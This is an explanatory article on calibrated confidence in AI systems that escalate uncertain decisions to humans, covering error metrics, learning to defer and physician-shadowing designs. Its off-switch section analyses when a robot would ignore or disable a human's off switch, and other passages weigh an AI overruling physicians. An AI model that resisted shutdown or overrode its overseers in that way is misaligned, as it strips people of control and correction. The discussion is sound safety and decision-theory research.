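# Calibrated confidence in AI systems that escalate uncertain decisions to humans

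## What does it mean for an AI system to escalate a decision, and what is calibrated confidence?

An AI system escalates a decision when it passes the decision to a human, or to another human if a person made it, instead of letting it stand. A program that reads X-rays might report the clear ones on its own and send the doubtful ones to a radiologist. Another program might monitor a physician's decisions and ask for a second opinion when the physician seems to have made a mistake. The system usually decides whether to escalate based on its confidence, which is the probability it assigns to a judgement being correct. The judgement can be the system's own answer or its claim that the physician is wrong. Confidence is calibrated when it matches how often such judgements are correct, so that 80% of the judgements given 80% confidence are correct.

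### The shadowing proposal

A forum comment from 17 March 2021, which no longer shows its author's name, briefly describes the physician version. It was a reply to the AI alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy, who had proposed that an AI should not make things worse than its user would have without it.

In the sketch, an AI "shadows" a physician, using the same patient data to predict what a good physician would decide and how the patient would fare after that decision. Once the real physician decides, the AI predicts how the patient will fare after the actual decision. It calls for a second opinion if the predicted outcome is substantially worse than the one for the good physician's decision and it has high confidence in that comparison. The commenter wrote that the machine must have a confidence level "or this won't work", and that high confidence takes many observations of similar situations.

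In a made-up example, a man comes in with chest pain. The AI predicts that a good physician would order a blood test for heart damage and keep him for a few hours, and that 1 in 100 similar patients treated this way would have a heart attack at home within a month. His physician instead sends him home with antacids, and the AI predicts that the risk after that choice is 6 in 100. The AI's confidence is the probability that sending him home really is a substantially worse decision, which is different from either prediction about the patient. If the AI has seen very few similar patients sent home with antacids, the gap between 1 and 6 could easily be due to chance, so its confidence should be low however alarming the gap looks.

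The example also shows what "wrong" means. The decision would be a mistake because a better one was available, even though the AI estimates that 94 of 100 such men would be fine at home.

The commenter did not explain where the model of a "good" physician comes from. The easiest route is to learn what physicians usually do, and a system of that kind is older than the comment. Hauskrecht, Batal and colleagues (2013), in *Outlier detection for patient monitoring and alerting*, used the records of heart-surgery patients at a teaching hospital in the Pittsburgh area. For each drug or laboratory test, a model estimated how probable it was that physicians would order it for a patient in a given state. The alert score was one minus the probability of the choice actually made, so a choice that physicians make 3% of the time in that state scored 0.97. (The choice also had to look unusual in the light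 of the next day's data before an alert went out.)

But the 0.97 measures how unusual the order is, not the probability that the physician is wrong. An unusual order may be right for an unusual patient, and many physicians may make the same mistake. Hauskrecht and colleagues treated the link between unusual and mistaken orders as a hypothesis to test. The 2021 sketch adds a comparison of outcomes, which their score leaves out.

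In daily use, AI Consult, a tool at the Penda Health clinics in Nairobi, is closer to shadowing. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes how a language model reads the patient's record each time the clinician finishes an important field, such as the diagnosis or the medications. It returns green for no concerns, yellow for moderate ones and red for safety-critical ones. The clinician can ignore a yellow signal but must open and acknowledge a red one, and makes the final decision in every case. The alert therefore goes back to the same clinician, whereas the 2021 sketch would bring in another one.

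This design uses no explicit probability. The model picks a colour by following written definitions and examples, so the wording of the prompt sets the threshold. In early testing, red alerts came up too often for missing patient history, so Penda moved the threshold by rewriting that rule to be more lenient. Red covers cases with a high probability *or* a high severity of harm. That is sensible for a clinic, but it means the colour doesn't show how confident the model is. A red alert might mean that a mistake is very probable, or that a mistake is only possible but would be dangerous.

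### Two designs that need different probabilities

The commenter ends by predicting that the AI's decisions will eventually become good enough that a hospital would do best to fire the physician, let the AI decide, and trust it to ask for a second opinion when it is not confident. This design differs from shadowing and depends on a different probability.

In self-doubt escalation, an AI system responsible for a decision hands it to a human when the system's estimated probability of being correct is low. *Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) studied language models that make this choice. A model predicts, for example, whether a guest will cancel a hotel booking or whether a lender will approve a loan. It passes the case to a human if its estimated chance of being right falls below a certain level, called the escalation threshold, and otherwise acts on its prediction. The content-moderation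 system in *LLM Performance Predictors* (2026) works the same way, except that a separate model, trained to estimate whether the first model's label is right, provides the confidence.

Shadowing is error-flag escalation. A physician makes the decision, and the AI must estimate the probability that the decision is wrong. If that probability is high, the AI calls for a second opinion.

You can't always work out how likely the physician is to be wrong from the AI's confidence in its own answer. If only one answer can be right and the AI is 90% sure of its own, then a physician who gave a different answer is at least 90% likely to be wrong. But in medicine there is often more than one right answer. Two antibiotics may both be good choices for an infection, so the AI can be 90% sure of its own choice and have no reason to object to the physician's. The AI can also be unsure of its own answer and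 still have good reason to think the physician is wrong. If it gives pneumonia 50% and heart failure 45%, and the physician has written down a panic attack, it has little idea which of its two diagnoses is right, but it gives the physician's at most 5%. An AI in charge of this patient should probably hand the case over, while an AI shadowing the physician has strong grounds to flag the diagnosis.

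The nearest formal treatment of the second probability comes from learning to defer, a method that trains a system to send each case to either the model or a human, whichever is more likely to be right. The system therefore has to estimate how reliable the human is. Verma and Nalisnick (2022), in *Calibrated Learning to Defer with One-vs-All Classifiers*, tested whether those estimates are calibrated, meaning that when the system gives the expert a 70% chance of being correct, the expert is correct in about 70 of 100 cases. They found that the leading method's estimates were not calibrated. In a simulation with a standard set of small photographs, the supposed probability was above 1 for 39.4% of the test images. The method could still send cases to the right place, because that only requires knowing which of two scores is larger, but its scores could not be used to tell how likely the expert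 was to be wrong.

Even a repaired version doesn't quite suit a shadowing AI, because Verma and Nalisnick estimated the expert's reliability from the case alone, before the expert had answered. The shadowing AI has seen the physician's decision, which should change its estimate a great deal. For example, a physician who is right about chest pain 95% of the time is much less likely to be right when she makes a bizarre decision.

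A second opinion can have other triggers. In *Direct Uncertainty Prediction for Medical Second Opinions*, Raghu, Blumer and colleagues (2018) trained models to identify patients on whom doctors would disagree. Such a patient may deserve a second opinion even when the first doctor is right. But predicted disagreement doesn't help catch a simple mistake on an easy case, where every other doctor would have agreed on the correct answer.

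### Calibration

The usual definition in machine learning is the one Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, gave. Confidence is perfectly calibrated if, for every value *p* between 0 and 1,

P(the judgement is correct | confidence = *p*) = *p*.

A single case cannot test this, because a confidence of 80% is compatible with either a correct or an incorrect judgement. You need a group of cases with similar confidence, so you can count how many judgements were correct. Here are 100 invented cases in three confidence bands.

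| Confidence | Cases | Correct | Actual frequency | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 50 | 40 | 80% | 10 points too high |
| 70% | 30 | 21 | 70% | none |
| 50% | 20 | 12 | 60% | 10 points too low |

In the top band the system is overconfident, which means that its stated confidence is above the actual frequency of being correct. In the bottom band it is underconfident. The same table works for both kinds of escalation, but "correct" changes its meaning. For self-doubt escalation, the AI's answer was correct in 40 of the 50 cases in the top band. For error-flag escalation, the physician really was wrong in 40 of them, and in the other 10 the AI was accusing a physician who had done nothing wrong. (The second count is much harder to obtain, because someone has to establish what the better decision would have been.)

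A reliability diagram plots this table, with confidence on the horizontal axis and actual frequency on the vertical axis. A perfectly calibrated system lies on the diagonal. The 90% band falls below the diagonal and the 50% band sits above it. Points above the diagonal show underconfidence, as Davis (2022) explained in *Confident AI*. The diagram does not show how many cases are behind each point, which is a drawback if one point is based on 5,000 cases and the next on six.

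Expected calibration error, or ECE, boils the diagram down to one number. Take the size of the gap in each band, ignore its direction, and average the gaps with each band weighted by its share of the cases:

ECE = (50/100 × 10) + (30/100 × 0) + (20/100 × 10) = 7 percentage points,

which papers usually write as 0.07. Ignoring the direction matters. The average confidence over all 100 cases is 76% and the system is correct in 73, so a check of the overall averages finds a gap of only 3 points. The overconfidence at the top and the underconfidence at the bottom have mostly cancelled out.

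One weakness of ECE is that it depends on how you draw the bands. If you put all 100 cases in one band, the ECE drops from 7 points to 3, though the system is the same. This also happens with real data. In *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026) computed the ECE of confidence scores read from the internal activity of small language models. On the same 842 questions, they got 0.050 with fifteen bands and 0.034 with ten.

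The weighting can also mislead, especially for error flags. Suppose a shadowing AI gives 99% confidence to 5 flags in 1,000 cases, and the physician was wrong in only 3 of the 5. The gap in that band is 39 points, but it adds only about 0.2 points to the ECE because the band is so small. Those 5 flags may be the only cases in which the AI interrupts anyone. For high-risk uses, Guo and colleagues also described a maximum calibration error, which reports the largest gap in any band instead of the average. It would catch this gap, but with only five cases in the band, it would also pick up large gaps caused by chance.

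### Discrimination

A system can have an expected calibration error (ECE) of zero and still be useless for deciding what to escalate. For example, two forecasters might each assign a confidence to the same 100 answers, 70 of which are correct.

Anna gives 100 answers, each with 70% confidence, and 70 of them are correct. Her calibration is perfect, but she can't tell the correct answers from the wrong ones. An escalation threshold of 80% would send all 100 answers to a human, and a threshold of 60% would send none.

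Ben attaches 99% to each of the 70 correct answers and 90% to each of the 30 incorrect ones. He is very badly calibrated, because none of the answers he gave 90% were correct, and his ECE is 27.7 points. But his confidence separates the correct answers from the incorrect ones perfectly, so a threshold of 95% sends all 30 mistakes to a human and no correct answers. Someone has to know Ben's habits to choose that threshold. Anybody who took his numbers literally and escalated everything below 80% would let all 30 mistakes through.

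Ben has better discrimination than Anna, meaning that he gives higher confidence to correct answers than to incorrect ones, regardless of the exact confidence values. Discrimination is usually measured by the AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the share of all possible pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer, here 70 × 30 = 2,100 pairs, in which the correct answer has the higher confidence, with ties counting as half. Anna scores 0.5, the same as guessing, because all her pairs are ties. Ben scores 1 because the correct answer has the higher confidence in every pair.

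Ben's confidence is also easier to correct. Once somebody has checked enough of his past answers, they can read his 99% as 100% and his 90% as 0%, which makes his forecasts perfect. Relabelling can't separate Anna's right answers from her wrong ones, because she gives them all the same confidence.

Medical statisticians have long known that a model can rank patients well by risk and still give poorly calibrated probabilities. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) uses a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant, with an AUROC of 0.91. Dividing all its estimates by 100 would leave the AUROC at 0.91, because the order of the patients would not change. But no estimate would then exceed 1%, and surgeons often use 10% as the threshold for choosing the more extensive operation.

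That case is hypothetical, but milder ones occur in practice. *Calibration* (Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues, 2019) compares two British models that predict the ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease, using a study of 2 million patients. The models ranked people almost equally well, with AUROCs of 0.771 for QRISK2 and 0.776 for NICE Framingham. QRISK2 was well calibrated, but NICE Framingham overestimated the risks. At the traditional threshold of 20%, QRISK2 would select 110 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74 for treatment, while NICE Framingham would select 206, nearly twice as many.

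Language models can fail in the same way as Anna. Ghosh and colleagues compared two measures of confidence on their 842 questions, of which the models answered about 28% correctly. The first was the confidence the models stated in words, converted into probabilities. The second was how far ten sampled answers to the same question agreed. Stated confidence had the better ECE (0.033 against 0.068), largely because it stayed close to the overall success rate. But agreement was about twice as good at separating questions the models got right from questions they got wrong. Agreement also had the better Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the confidence and the result (1 for correct, 0 for incorrect) and rewards both calibration and discrimination. The models had at most 7 billion parameters, so the exact figures may not carry over to larger ones. But it follows from the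 definition of ECE that a model of any size can get a good ECE by keeping its confidence close to its overall success rate.

Training can cause the same problem. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, trained an 8-billion-parameter model with a reward for matching its stated confidence to its results. The ECE fell during training, but the AUROC did not rise, so the model was no better at telling which of its answers were wrong. The ECE fell mostly because the model redistributed its answers among a few frequently used confidence values until the average was about right.

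## Why does the decision to escalate depend on a calibrated probability?

An escalation threshold comes from comparing the burden of involving a human with the harm a mistake would do. Escalating always imposes that burden, but acting alone does harm only if the system is wrong, so the system has to multiply the harm by the probability of a mistake. If that probability is wrong, the comparison can be wrong too.

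### The threshold for self-doubt

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju derive the threshold for an AI that makes the decision itself. Let *p* be the probability that its answer is correct, c_w the cost of acting on a wrong answer, and c_l the cost of human review, which is mostly labour. Correct answers cost nothing, so acting costs (1 − *p*) × c_w on average. Escalating costs c_l every time. The AI should therefore escalate when

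c_l < (1 − *p*) × c_w, or equivalently *p* < 1 − c_l/c_w.

Suppose a review costs $10 and a mistake costs $40. The mistake costs 4 times as much, so the threshold is 1 − 1/4 = 75%. Acting on an answer with 80% confidence costs $8 on average, which is less than a review. At 70% confidence, acting costs $12 on average, so the review is cheaper. If a mistake costs $100 instead, the threshold rises to 1 − 1/10 = 90%. The answer with 80% confidence should then go to a human, because acting on it costs $20 on average.

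The *p* in this derivation is how often such answers really are correct, but the AI only has its own confidence. The theorem therefore assumes perfect calibration. Suppose an AI is right in only 60% of the cases to which it gives 80%. With the $40 mistake it acts on all of them, expecting to lose $8 per case, and loses $16, when a review would have cost $10. (Underconfidence wastes money too, on needless reviews.)

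The confidence doesn't have to be exact everywhere. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) illustrates this with a threshold of 80%. Once the probability is above 80%, it doesn't matter whether it is also above 88% or 96%. So if every case has the same costs, the AI's confidence only has to be on the correct side of one threshold. But costs usually vary. In the example above, 80% confidence was enough for a $40 mistake but too low for a $100 one. An AI that handles both kinds of case needs confidence that is accurate around both thresholds.

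### Chow's reject option

The rule is nearly seventy years old. In 1957 C. K. Chow of the Burroughs Corporation was working on machines that read numerals printed in magnetic ink on business documents such as cheques. Poor printing made some characters ambiguous, so Chow let the machine reject a character instead of guessing. The 1957 paper, which Agrawala (1977), in *Machine Recognition of Patterns*, reprinted, assigns a cost to misreading a character (w_m), rejecting it (w_r) and reading it correctly (w_c). The machine should reject when the probability of the most likely character is below

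(w_m − w_r)/(w_m − w_c).

If correct readings cost nothing, this becomes 1 − w_r/w_m, which is the same threshold that DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju use for language models.

Chow also allowed some mistakes to count as worse than others. Reading a four as an asterisk, for instance, may be less serious than reading it as a nine. The probability of the most likely answer is then not enough to decide. *A Connection Between Learning to Reject and Bhattacharyya Divergences* (2025) gives the general rule, which is to reject when the expected loss from the prediction is at least the loss from rejecting. For example, an AI might be 90% sure that a patient has heartburn. It can probably let that answer stand if the other 10% is on a pulled muscle, but it should probably hand the case over if the 10% is on a heart attack. So it needs calibrated probabilities for the alternatives as well as for its preferred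 answer.

In 1970 Chow returned to the trade-off between errors and rejections. If the machine's probabilities are right, you can calculate its error rate from how many characters it rejects at each threshold, without knowing any of the correct answers. Keinosuke Fukunaga and David Kessell tried this in another paper that Agrawala reprinted. When the machine had to estimate its probabilities from a limited sample, the calculated error rate was lower than the real one, which means the machine was overconfident. The probabilities depend on the noise, and Chow had already conceded in 1957 that realistic estimates of it are hard to get.

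### When the human can be wrong too

So far, human review has been a fixed cost. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju count the human's preference as the right answer, so an escalated case can't go wrong. But a radiologist can misread an X-ray. Learning to defer takes this into account. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, consider the case where all mistakes cost the same and asking the human is free. The best rule is then to defer when

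P(the human is right) ≥ the probability of the model's most likely answer.

An AI should decide whether to escalate an X-ray by comparing its confidence with the radiologist's accuracy on similar X-rays. At 70% confidence, it should keep the case if the radiologist is right about only 60% of them. Even at 95% confidence, it should hand the case over if the radiologist is right about 99% of them.

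Mozannar and Sontag note that you can add a cost for asking the expert. With the costs from the self-doubt rule, the AI should escalate when

P(the human is right) − *p* > c_l/c_w.

If a mistake costs 4 times as much as a review, escalating is worthwhile only when the human's chance of being right is more than 25 percentage points higher than the AI's. A calibrated AI should therefore escalate when its confidence is below 75% if the human is always right, or below 65% if the human is right 90% of the time.

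The AI now needs two calibrated probabilities, one about itself and one about the human. Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues (2026) proved in *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration* that the rejector, the part of the system that chooses whether the human or the model decides, must be calibrated finely enough to identify the cases where the human is better and the cases where the model is better. This is difficult partly because the human may know things that neither the model nor the rejector can see, as a doctor does who has treated the same patient for years. Such knowledge is also why a human can beat even an ideal model.

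Comparing the two probabilities is the best way to use a given model, but a different model might work better with the same human. In an example by Mozannar and Sontag, the cases fall into two groups, and an expert is always right on the larger one. The model can only separate the answers with a straight line. Trained alone, it is fitted to both groups and probably does badly on both. If the designers train it together with the rejector, the model can specialise in the smaller group, and the rejector can send the rest to the expert.

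### When to question a physician

For error-flag escalation, let *q* be the probability that the physician is wrong, L the harm if a mistake stands, g the chance that a second opinion corrects it, and c the cost of the second opinion. If the AI does nothing, the expected harm is q × L. If it calls for a second opinion, the hospital pays c and the expected harm falls to q × (1 − g) × L. The second opinion is worthwhile when the reduction in harm is greater than the cost:

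q × g × L > c, or equivalently q > c/(g × L).

In the chest pain example, the physician's decision raises the man's risk of a heart attack at home from 1% to 6%, if the AI's predictions are right. Suppose a heart attack at home is 1,000 times as bad as the burden of one second opinion, which we use as the unit (c = 1). The decision adds 5 percentage points of risk, so the harm of the mistake is L = 0.05 × 1,000 = 50. If a second opinion corrects 70% of such mistakes, the threshold is 1/(0.7 × 50), or about 3%. For a milder mistake with L = 5, it is about 29%.

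So the AI should sometimes question a physician who is probably right. Imagine 100 patients like this man, each with a 5% probability that the physician is wrong. Second opinions for all of them cost 100 units. On average, the physician is wrong about five patients, and the second opinions correct 3.5 of those mistakes, which prevents 175 units of harm. The calls are worthwhile even though about 95 are false alarms. Requiring the AI to have high confidence before it calls anyone, as the 2021 commenter wanted, is too strict when the mistake is dangerous and a second opinion costs little.

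A low threshold still needs a calibrated probability, and small errors matter more. If the threshold is 3%, an AI that estimates 2% when the true probability is 4% makes the wrong choice. The same two-point error would hardly ever matter with a threshold of 29%.

The threshold rises when reviewers are scarce. Suppose a hospital can provide 20 second opinions a day, but 200 patients are above the threshold. It should rank them by q × g × L and take the top 20. If the last patient to get a second opinion has an expected benefit of 7 units, a second opinion for anyone else must have an expected benefit of at least 7 units, instead of 1, to be justified. The threshold for a mistake with L = 50 rises from 3% to 20%. A case with L = 5 no longer qualifies, because the benefit would be only 3.5 units even if a mistake were certain. Chow's 1957 paper describes a similar approach to character reading,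 in which the designer fixes the share of characters to reject and that share determines the threshold.

False alarms can also raise the threshold. The second doctor might talk the first out of a correct decision. If this happens in 2% of the cases where the first doctor was right, and does the same 50 units of harm, the threshold for the man with chest pain rises from about 3% to 5.6%. Physicians who have seen many false alarms may also stop taking alarms seriously. If second opinions then correct only 35% of mistakes instead of 70%, the original threshold doubles to 5.7%. A busy hospital with tired physicians might therefore be right to require high confidence before raising an alarm, but only because of these effects.

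### Overruling the physician

The 2021 commenter expected the AI to replace the physician eventually, once a second human opinion added too little to be worth having. The commenter's example was AlphaGo Zero, a program that plays the board game Go. If it rates a player's move as bad, another Go master's opinion would probably not improve that rating.

Whether replacement is better depends on how often the AI's decision would be wrong. In the simplest case, the AI and the physician disagree, exactly one of them is right, and a mistake by either does the same harm. The AI is then wrong with probability 1 − q. With L = 50, g = 0.7 and c = 1, and with second opinions that never spoil a correct decision, the expected losses are:

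| Probability that the physician is wrong | Let the decision stand | Second opinion | Use the AI's decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1 | 1.3 | 49 |
| 40% | 20 | 7 | 30 |
| 90% | 45 | 14.5 | 5 |

The AI should let the physician's decision stand if it puts the probability that the physician is wrong below about 3%, and ask for a second opinion if the probability is between 3% and 75%. Above 75%, it should replace the decision rather than ask for a second opinion.

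The upper threshold depends strongly on how good the second opinion is. If the second doctor can see the AI's reasons and corrects 95% of mistakes, replacement is better only when the probability that the physician is wrong exceeds about 93%. Overconfidence is also risky. Suppose the AI estimates a 90% chance that the physician is wrong, but the physician is wrong in only 70% of such cases. With the original second doctor, replacement costs 15 units on average and a second opinion costs 11.5, so the AI wrongly chooses replacement, and no human checks the result.

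In practice, 1 − q is often the wrong figure for the AI's own error rate, because the AI's decision and the physician's may both be acceptable or both be wrong. An AI that can overrule physicians therefore needs a calibrated probability that its own decision is right, as well as the probability that theirs is wrong.

### The off-switch game

AI safety researchers have studied a similar choice, in which a machine can let a human stop it or prevent the human from doing so. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models this choice as a game between a human and a robot. The robot's goal is to do what is best for the human, but it is unsure what that is. It can carry out its plan without asking, switch itself off, or propose the plan and wait for the human to either allow it or switch the robot off. Switching off is worth 0 to the human, and the plan's value may be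 positive or negative.

For example, suppose the robot gives its plan an 80% chance of being worth +10 to the human and a 20% chance of being worth −20. Going ahead is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4 on average. A human who always knows what is good for her would allow the good plan and stop the bad one, so waiting is worth 0.8 × 10 = 8. The robot gains 4 by leaving the off switch alone, because it learns from the human's choice whether the plan is good.

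Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that with a perfectly rational human, waiting is never worse than the other options, and is strictly better if the robot thinks the plan could be either good or bad. This holds even if the robot is very confident, because asking doesn't reduce the payoff in the game. If asking reduced the payoff by 5 in the example, the robot would do better to go ahead, and there would again be a threshold, as in the self-doubt rule.

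The result changes when the human can make mistakes. Suppose she makes the wrong choice 10% of the time, whether the plan is good or bad. Waiting is then worth 0.8 × 0.9 × 10 − 0.2 × 0.1 × 20 = 6.8, which is still better than 4. But if she is wrong more than a third of the time, the robot does better by ignoring her. Sometimes we would want this. The paper's example is a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, where giving the child an off switch would be irresponsible.

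The danger is that an overconfident robot will go ahead when it should wait for the human. Suppose it gives the plan a 98% chance of being good when the right figure is 80%. It calculates that going ahead is worth 9.4 and that waiting for the human, who is wrong 10% of the time, is worth about 8.8. So it goes ahead and gets 4 on average, when waiting would have given it 6.8. At 98% confidence, it would wait only for a human who is wrong less than about 4% of the time, and at 100% confidence, only for one who is never wrong.

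Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also give a formula for the case where the robot's belief about the plan's value follows a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ². The advantage of waiting over the best alternative is

Δ = σ² × E[π′] − |μ| × P(correction).

Here π′ is how steeply the human's probability of allowing the plan rises with the plan's real value, and a correction means she overrides the robot's best guess. The first term is large when the robot is uncertain and the human's choices follow what is good for her. The second is what the robot would expect to lose if her interventions were random. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the analysis to any beliefs and any pattern of human error, and finds that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics. In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025), the human signals her preferences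 to the robot. If she is not fully rational, the robot again leaves the switch alone only if it is uncertain.

A robot made as uncertain as possible can't tell which plans are worth proposing. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched what the evidence justified. Extra uncertainty made it more willing to wait but less useful, and this loss of usefulness was greater when it had more actions to choose from.

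In this game, the robot is uncertain about what the human wants, whereas a medical AI is mostly uncertain about the patient. The two kinds of uncertainty can overlap, because even a robot that knows exactly what the human wants may lack a fact that she has. The human is also the robot's only source of information in the game. With another source, the robot might have a reason to disable the switch, learn what it needs there, and then decide for itself whether to go ahead.

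## Is it enough for confidence to be calibrated on average?

Calibration on average is not enough, because it describes a group of cases, and an AI has to decide whether to escalate each one. Its confidence can perfectly match how often it is right across all its cases, and it can still send the wrong ones to a human.

### What an average can hide

An AI can fail in the same way as Anna, who gave every answer a confidence of 70%. If the physicians at a hospital are wrong in 5% of their decisions, an AI that gives every decision a 5% probability of being wrong is perfectly calibrated, but any threshold will flag either every decision or none.

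A subtler failure occurs when underconfidence in one group cancels overconfidence in another. Suppose an AI gives 90% confidence to 100 answers about younger patients and 100 about older ones. It gets 99 of the first group and 81 of the second right, or 180 out of 200, so its overall calibration error is zero. If a mistake is 8 times as bad as an unnecessary review, the AI should escalate when its confidence is below 1 − 1/8 = 87.5%, so it acts on all 200 answers. That is fine for the younger patients, but for the older ones the expected harm of acting is 0.19 × 8 = 1.52 times that of a review, so the AI should have escalated those cases.

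This kind of error is called grouping loss. *Beyond calibration* (2022) describes a classifier that is calibrated and always gives the best possible answer, yet has the wrong confidence in every case. The AI in the example could be like this. To choose the likelier of two answers, it only has to determine which side of 50% the probability is on. Both 81% and 99% are above 50%, but the escalation threshold falls between them. *Reconfidencing LLMs from the Grouping Loss Perspective* (2024) tests language models for the same problem by comparing error rates among sub-groups of answers with the same confidence.

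Multicalibration is a stricter standard that rules out some of these cancellations. It requires confidence to be calibrated within each of many specified groups, which may overlap. Ursula Hébert-Johnson and colleagues introduced it in 2018 as a standard of fairness. In the example, an AI multicalibrated by age could not give 90% to everyone, but it could give 99% to the younger patients and 81% to the older ones. Errors can still cancel inside a group, for example between older patients with and without diabetes. Someone also has to choose the groups and find enough cases for each.

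When physicians are rarely wrong, easy cases dominate the expected calibration error (ECE), as they did for the shadowing AI with only 5 flags in 1,000 cases. Bands with equal numbers of cases don't help much, because easy cases fill most of them.

Strong, Men and Noble (2025), in *Trustworthy and Practical AI for Healthcare*, proposed an imbalanced ECE to deal with this. It averages the same gaps but gives each band the weight

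(1 − γ) × (the band's share of the cases) + γ × (1/M),

where M is the number of bands and γ is between 0 and 1. At γ = 0 this is the ordinary ECE, and at γ = 1 every band counts equally. Strong and colleagues used ten bands and γ = 0.3. For the shadowing AI, the weight of the band with the 5 flags rises from 0.5% to 3.35%, so its gap of 39 points adds 1.3 points to the total instead of 0.2.

One test of imbalanced ECE used a language model that read reports of spinal scans and estimated the probability that a disorder was present. About 95% of the labels were negative. The best version of the model had an ECE of 0.01, which looks excellent, but an imbalanced ECE of 0.08. Some of the difference may be chance, because a test set of 540 examples should contain only about 27 positive ones, spread over several bands. Imbalanced ECE also gives more weight to the bands with the least data.

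*An Empirical Analysis of Calibration and Selective Prediction* (2026) also provides evidence that calibration on the rare cases matters. It examined a model that predicts 25 clinical conditions from several kinds of patient data. For many conditions, setting aside the model's least confident predictions failed to improve its performance on the rest. The gains tended to be smaller, or even negative, where the model was badly calibrated on patients who had the condition.

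Improving average calibration may not change which cases go to a human. Many recalibration methods improve the confidence values but keep them in the same order. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) points out that these methods leave every ranking error in place. A hospital with capacity for 20 second opinions a day would therefore give them to the same 20 patients as before.

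ECE can also be a poor guide to which system works best with doctors. *A framework for assessing joint human-AI systems based on uncertainty estimation* (Konuk, Welch and colleagues, 2024) compared seven ways of training or adjusting a model that classifies ovarian tumours on ultrasound. Each model referred its uncertain cases to doctors. On images from hospitals and devices like those in the training data, an ensemble of models had the best ECE, 0.027. A model with rescaled confidence had an ECE of 0.053 but performed best with the doctors when each system referred its ideal share of cases. The differences in joint performance were small, so this is weak evidence for rescaling but a good reason not to choose a system by its ECE.

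### When the AI and the physician disagree

Suppose an AI is 90% confident in its answer and a physician disagrees. The 90% figure indicates how likely the physician is to be wrong only if the AI has already taken the disagreement into account. Often it hasn't, because it bases its confidence on the patient's data alone. The disagreement is then new evidence that the AI has made a mistake.

Take a decision with two possible answers, such as whether a bone is broken. The AI is right with probability 0.90 and the physician with probability 0.85. Assume that their errors are independent, meaning that the physician is right 85% of the time whether or not the AI is right. In 1,000 such cases we would expect:

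| | Physician right | Physician wrong |
|---|---|---|
| AI right | 765 | 135 |
| AI wrong | 85 | 15 |

They disagree in 135 + 85 = 220 cases, and the AI is right in only 135 of them, or 61%.

More generally, if the AI's confidence before the disagreement is *p* and the physician's accuracy is *h*, the probability that the AI is right after a disagreement is

*p*(1 − *h*) / [*p*(1 − *h*) + (1 − *p*)*h*].

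For this to reach 90% when *h* = 0.85, *p* has to be about 98%.

An AI that ignores this will overrule physicians too often. Suppose, as before, that a mistake loses 50 units, getting a second opinion loses 1, and a second opinion corrects 70% of mistakes. An AI that still trusts its 90% confidence expects to lose 5 units by using its own answer, so it overrules the physician. It actually loses 19.3 units on average, while getting a second opinion would have lost 10.2.

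Small errors in confidence also grow when the AI and the human disagree. If the AI gives 98% confidence to answers that are right 94% of the time, it will estimate that it is right in about 90% of disagreements, when the correct figure is 73%. This 17-point error comes from a four-point error in the original confidence, and an ECE of 0.04 would usually look respectable.

The independence assumption is doubtful, because some patients are hard for everyone. Suppose the AI and the physician are both wrong in 50 of the 1,000 cases instead of 15, with the same overall accuracies. The AI alone is then right in 100 cases and the physician alone in 50, so the AI wins 67% of the disagreements. That is better for the AI, but 50 of the physician's 150 mistakes now produce no disagreement at all. (If the physician were the more accurate of the two, shared errors would make the AI's position in a disagreement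 worse.)

Shared difficulty also affects the 98% figure. Konuk and colleagues found that doctors made more mistakes on the scans about which the AI was less certain. Doctors' average accuracy therefore understates how well they do on cases where the AI is more certain. Suppose the AI is 98% confident on a set of cases, the doctor is right on 95% of them, and their errors on those cases are independent. When they disagree, the AI is right only 72% of the time. Its initial confidence would have to be about 99.4% for it to be 90% sure after a disagreement.

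The calculation can go wrong in the other direction if the AI and the physician rely on the same evidence. Nalisnick and colleagues studied a general version of this calculation, which combines a model's probabilities with a record of how often the human confuses one answer with another. If the AI has already extracted everything useful from a scan and the physician has seen nothing else, her answer adds no information, and the AI's 90% should stay at 90% whatever she says. But the formula would count the same evidence twice, lowering the probability to 61% if she disagreed and raising it to 98% if she agreed.

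Their experiments fit this explanation. When people and a model classified the same photographs, the best-calibrated version of the model never gave the best combined predictions. It did in another test, where the model saw images of skin lesions and a simulated expert saw only the patient's age and sex and the lesion's location. Before using the disagreement formula, a designer therefore needs to know how much of the AI's evidence the physician shares and how accurate each of them is.

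### Estimating where the human is better

A system also has to estimate how likely the human is to be right about the case at hand. The standard learning-to-defer method from Mozannar and Sontag sometimes puts this probability above 1 because it treats "ask the human" as one more possible answer next to the diagnoses. A softmax function turns the scores for all these answers into shares that add up to 1. If training works perfectly, a human with accuracy *P* gets a share of *P*/(1 + *P*), so a human who is always right gets one half. A share of *s* therefore corresponds to an accuracy of *s*/(1 − *s*). But training can produce a share above one half, and a share of 0.6 corresponds to an impossible accuracy of 150%.

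When Verma and Nalisnick capped these estimates at 100%, the ECE was still 7.58% and the system was overconfident about the expert. Their alternative, a one-vs-all loss, trains a separate yes-or-no estimate of whether the expert will be right, and this estimate can't exceed 100%. It reduced the ECE to 3.01%. In a test on skin lesions, with a simulated expert who was right 74% of the time, the new method's estimates of the expert's errors were also much closer to the truth. Neither improvement reduced the system's overall accuracy.

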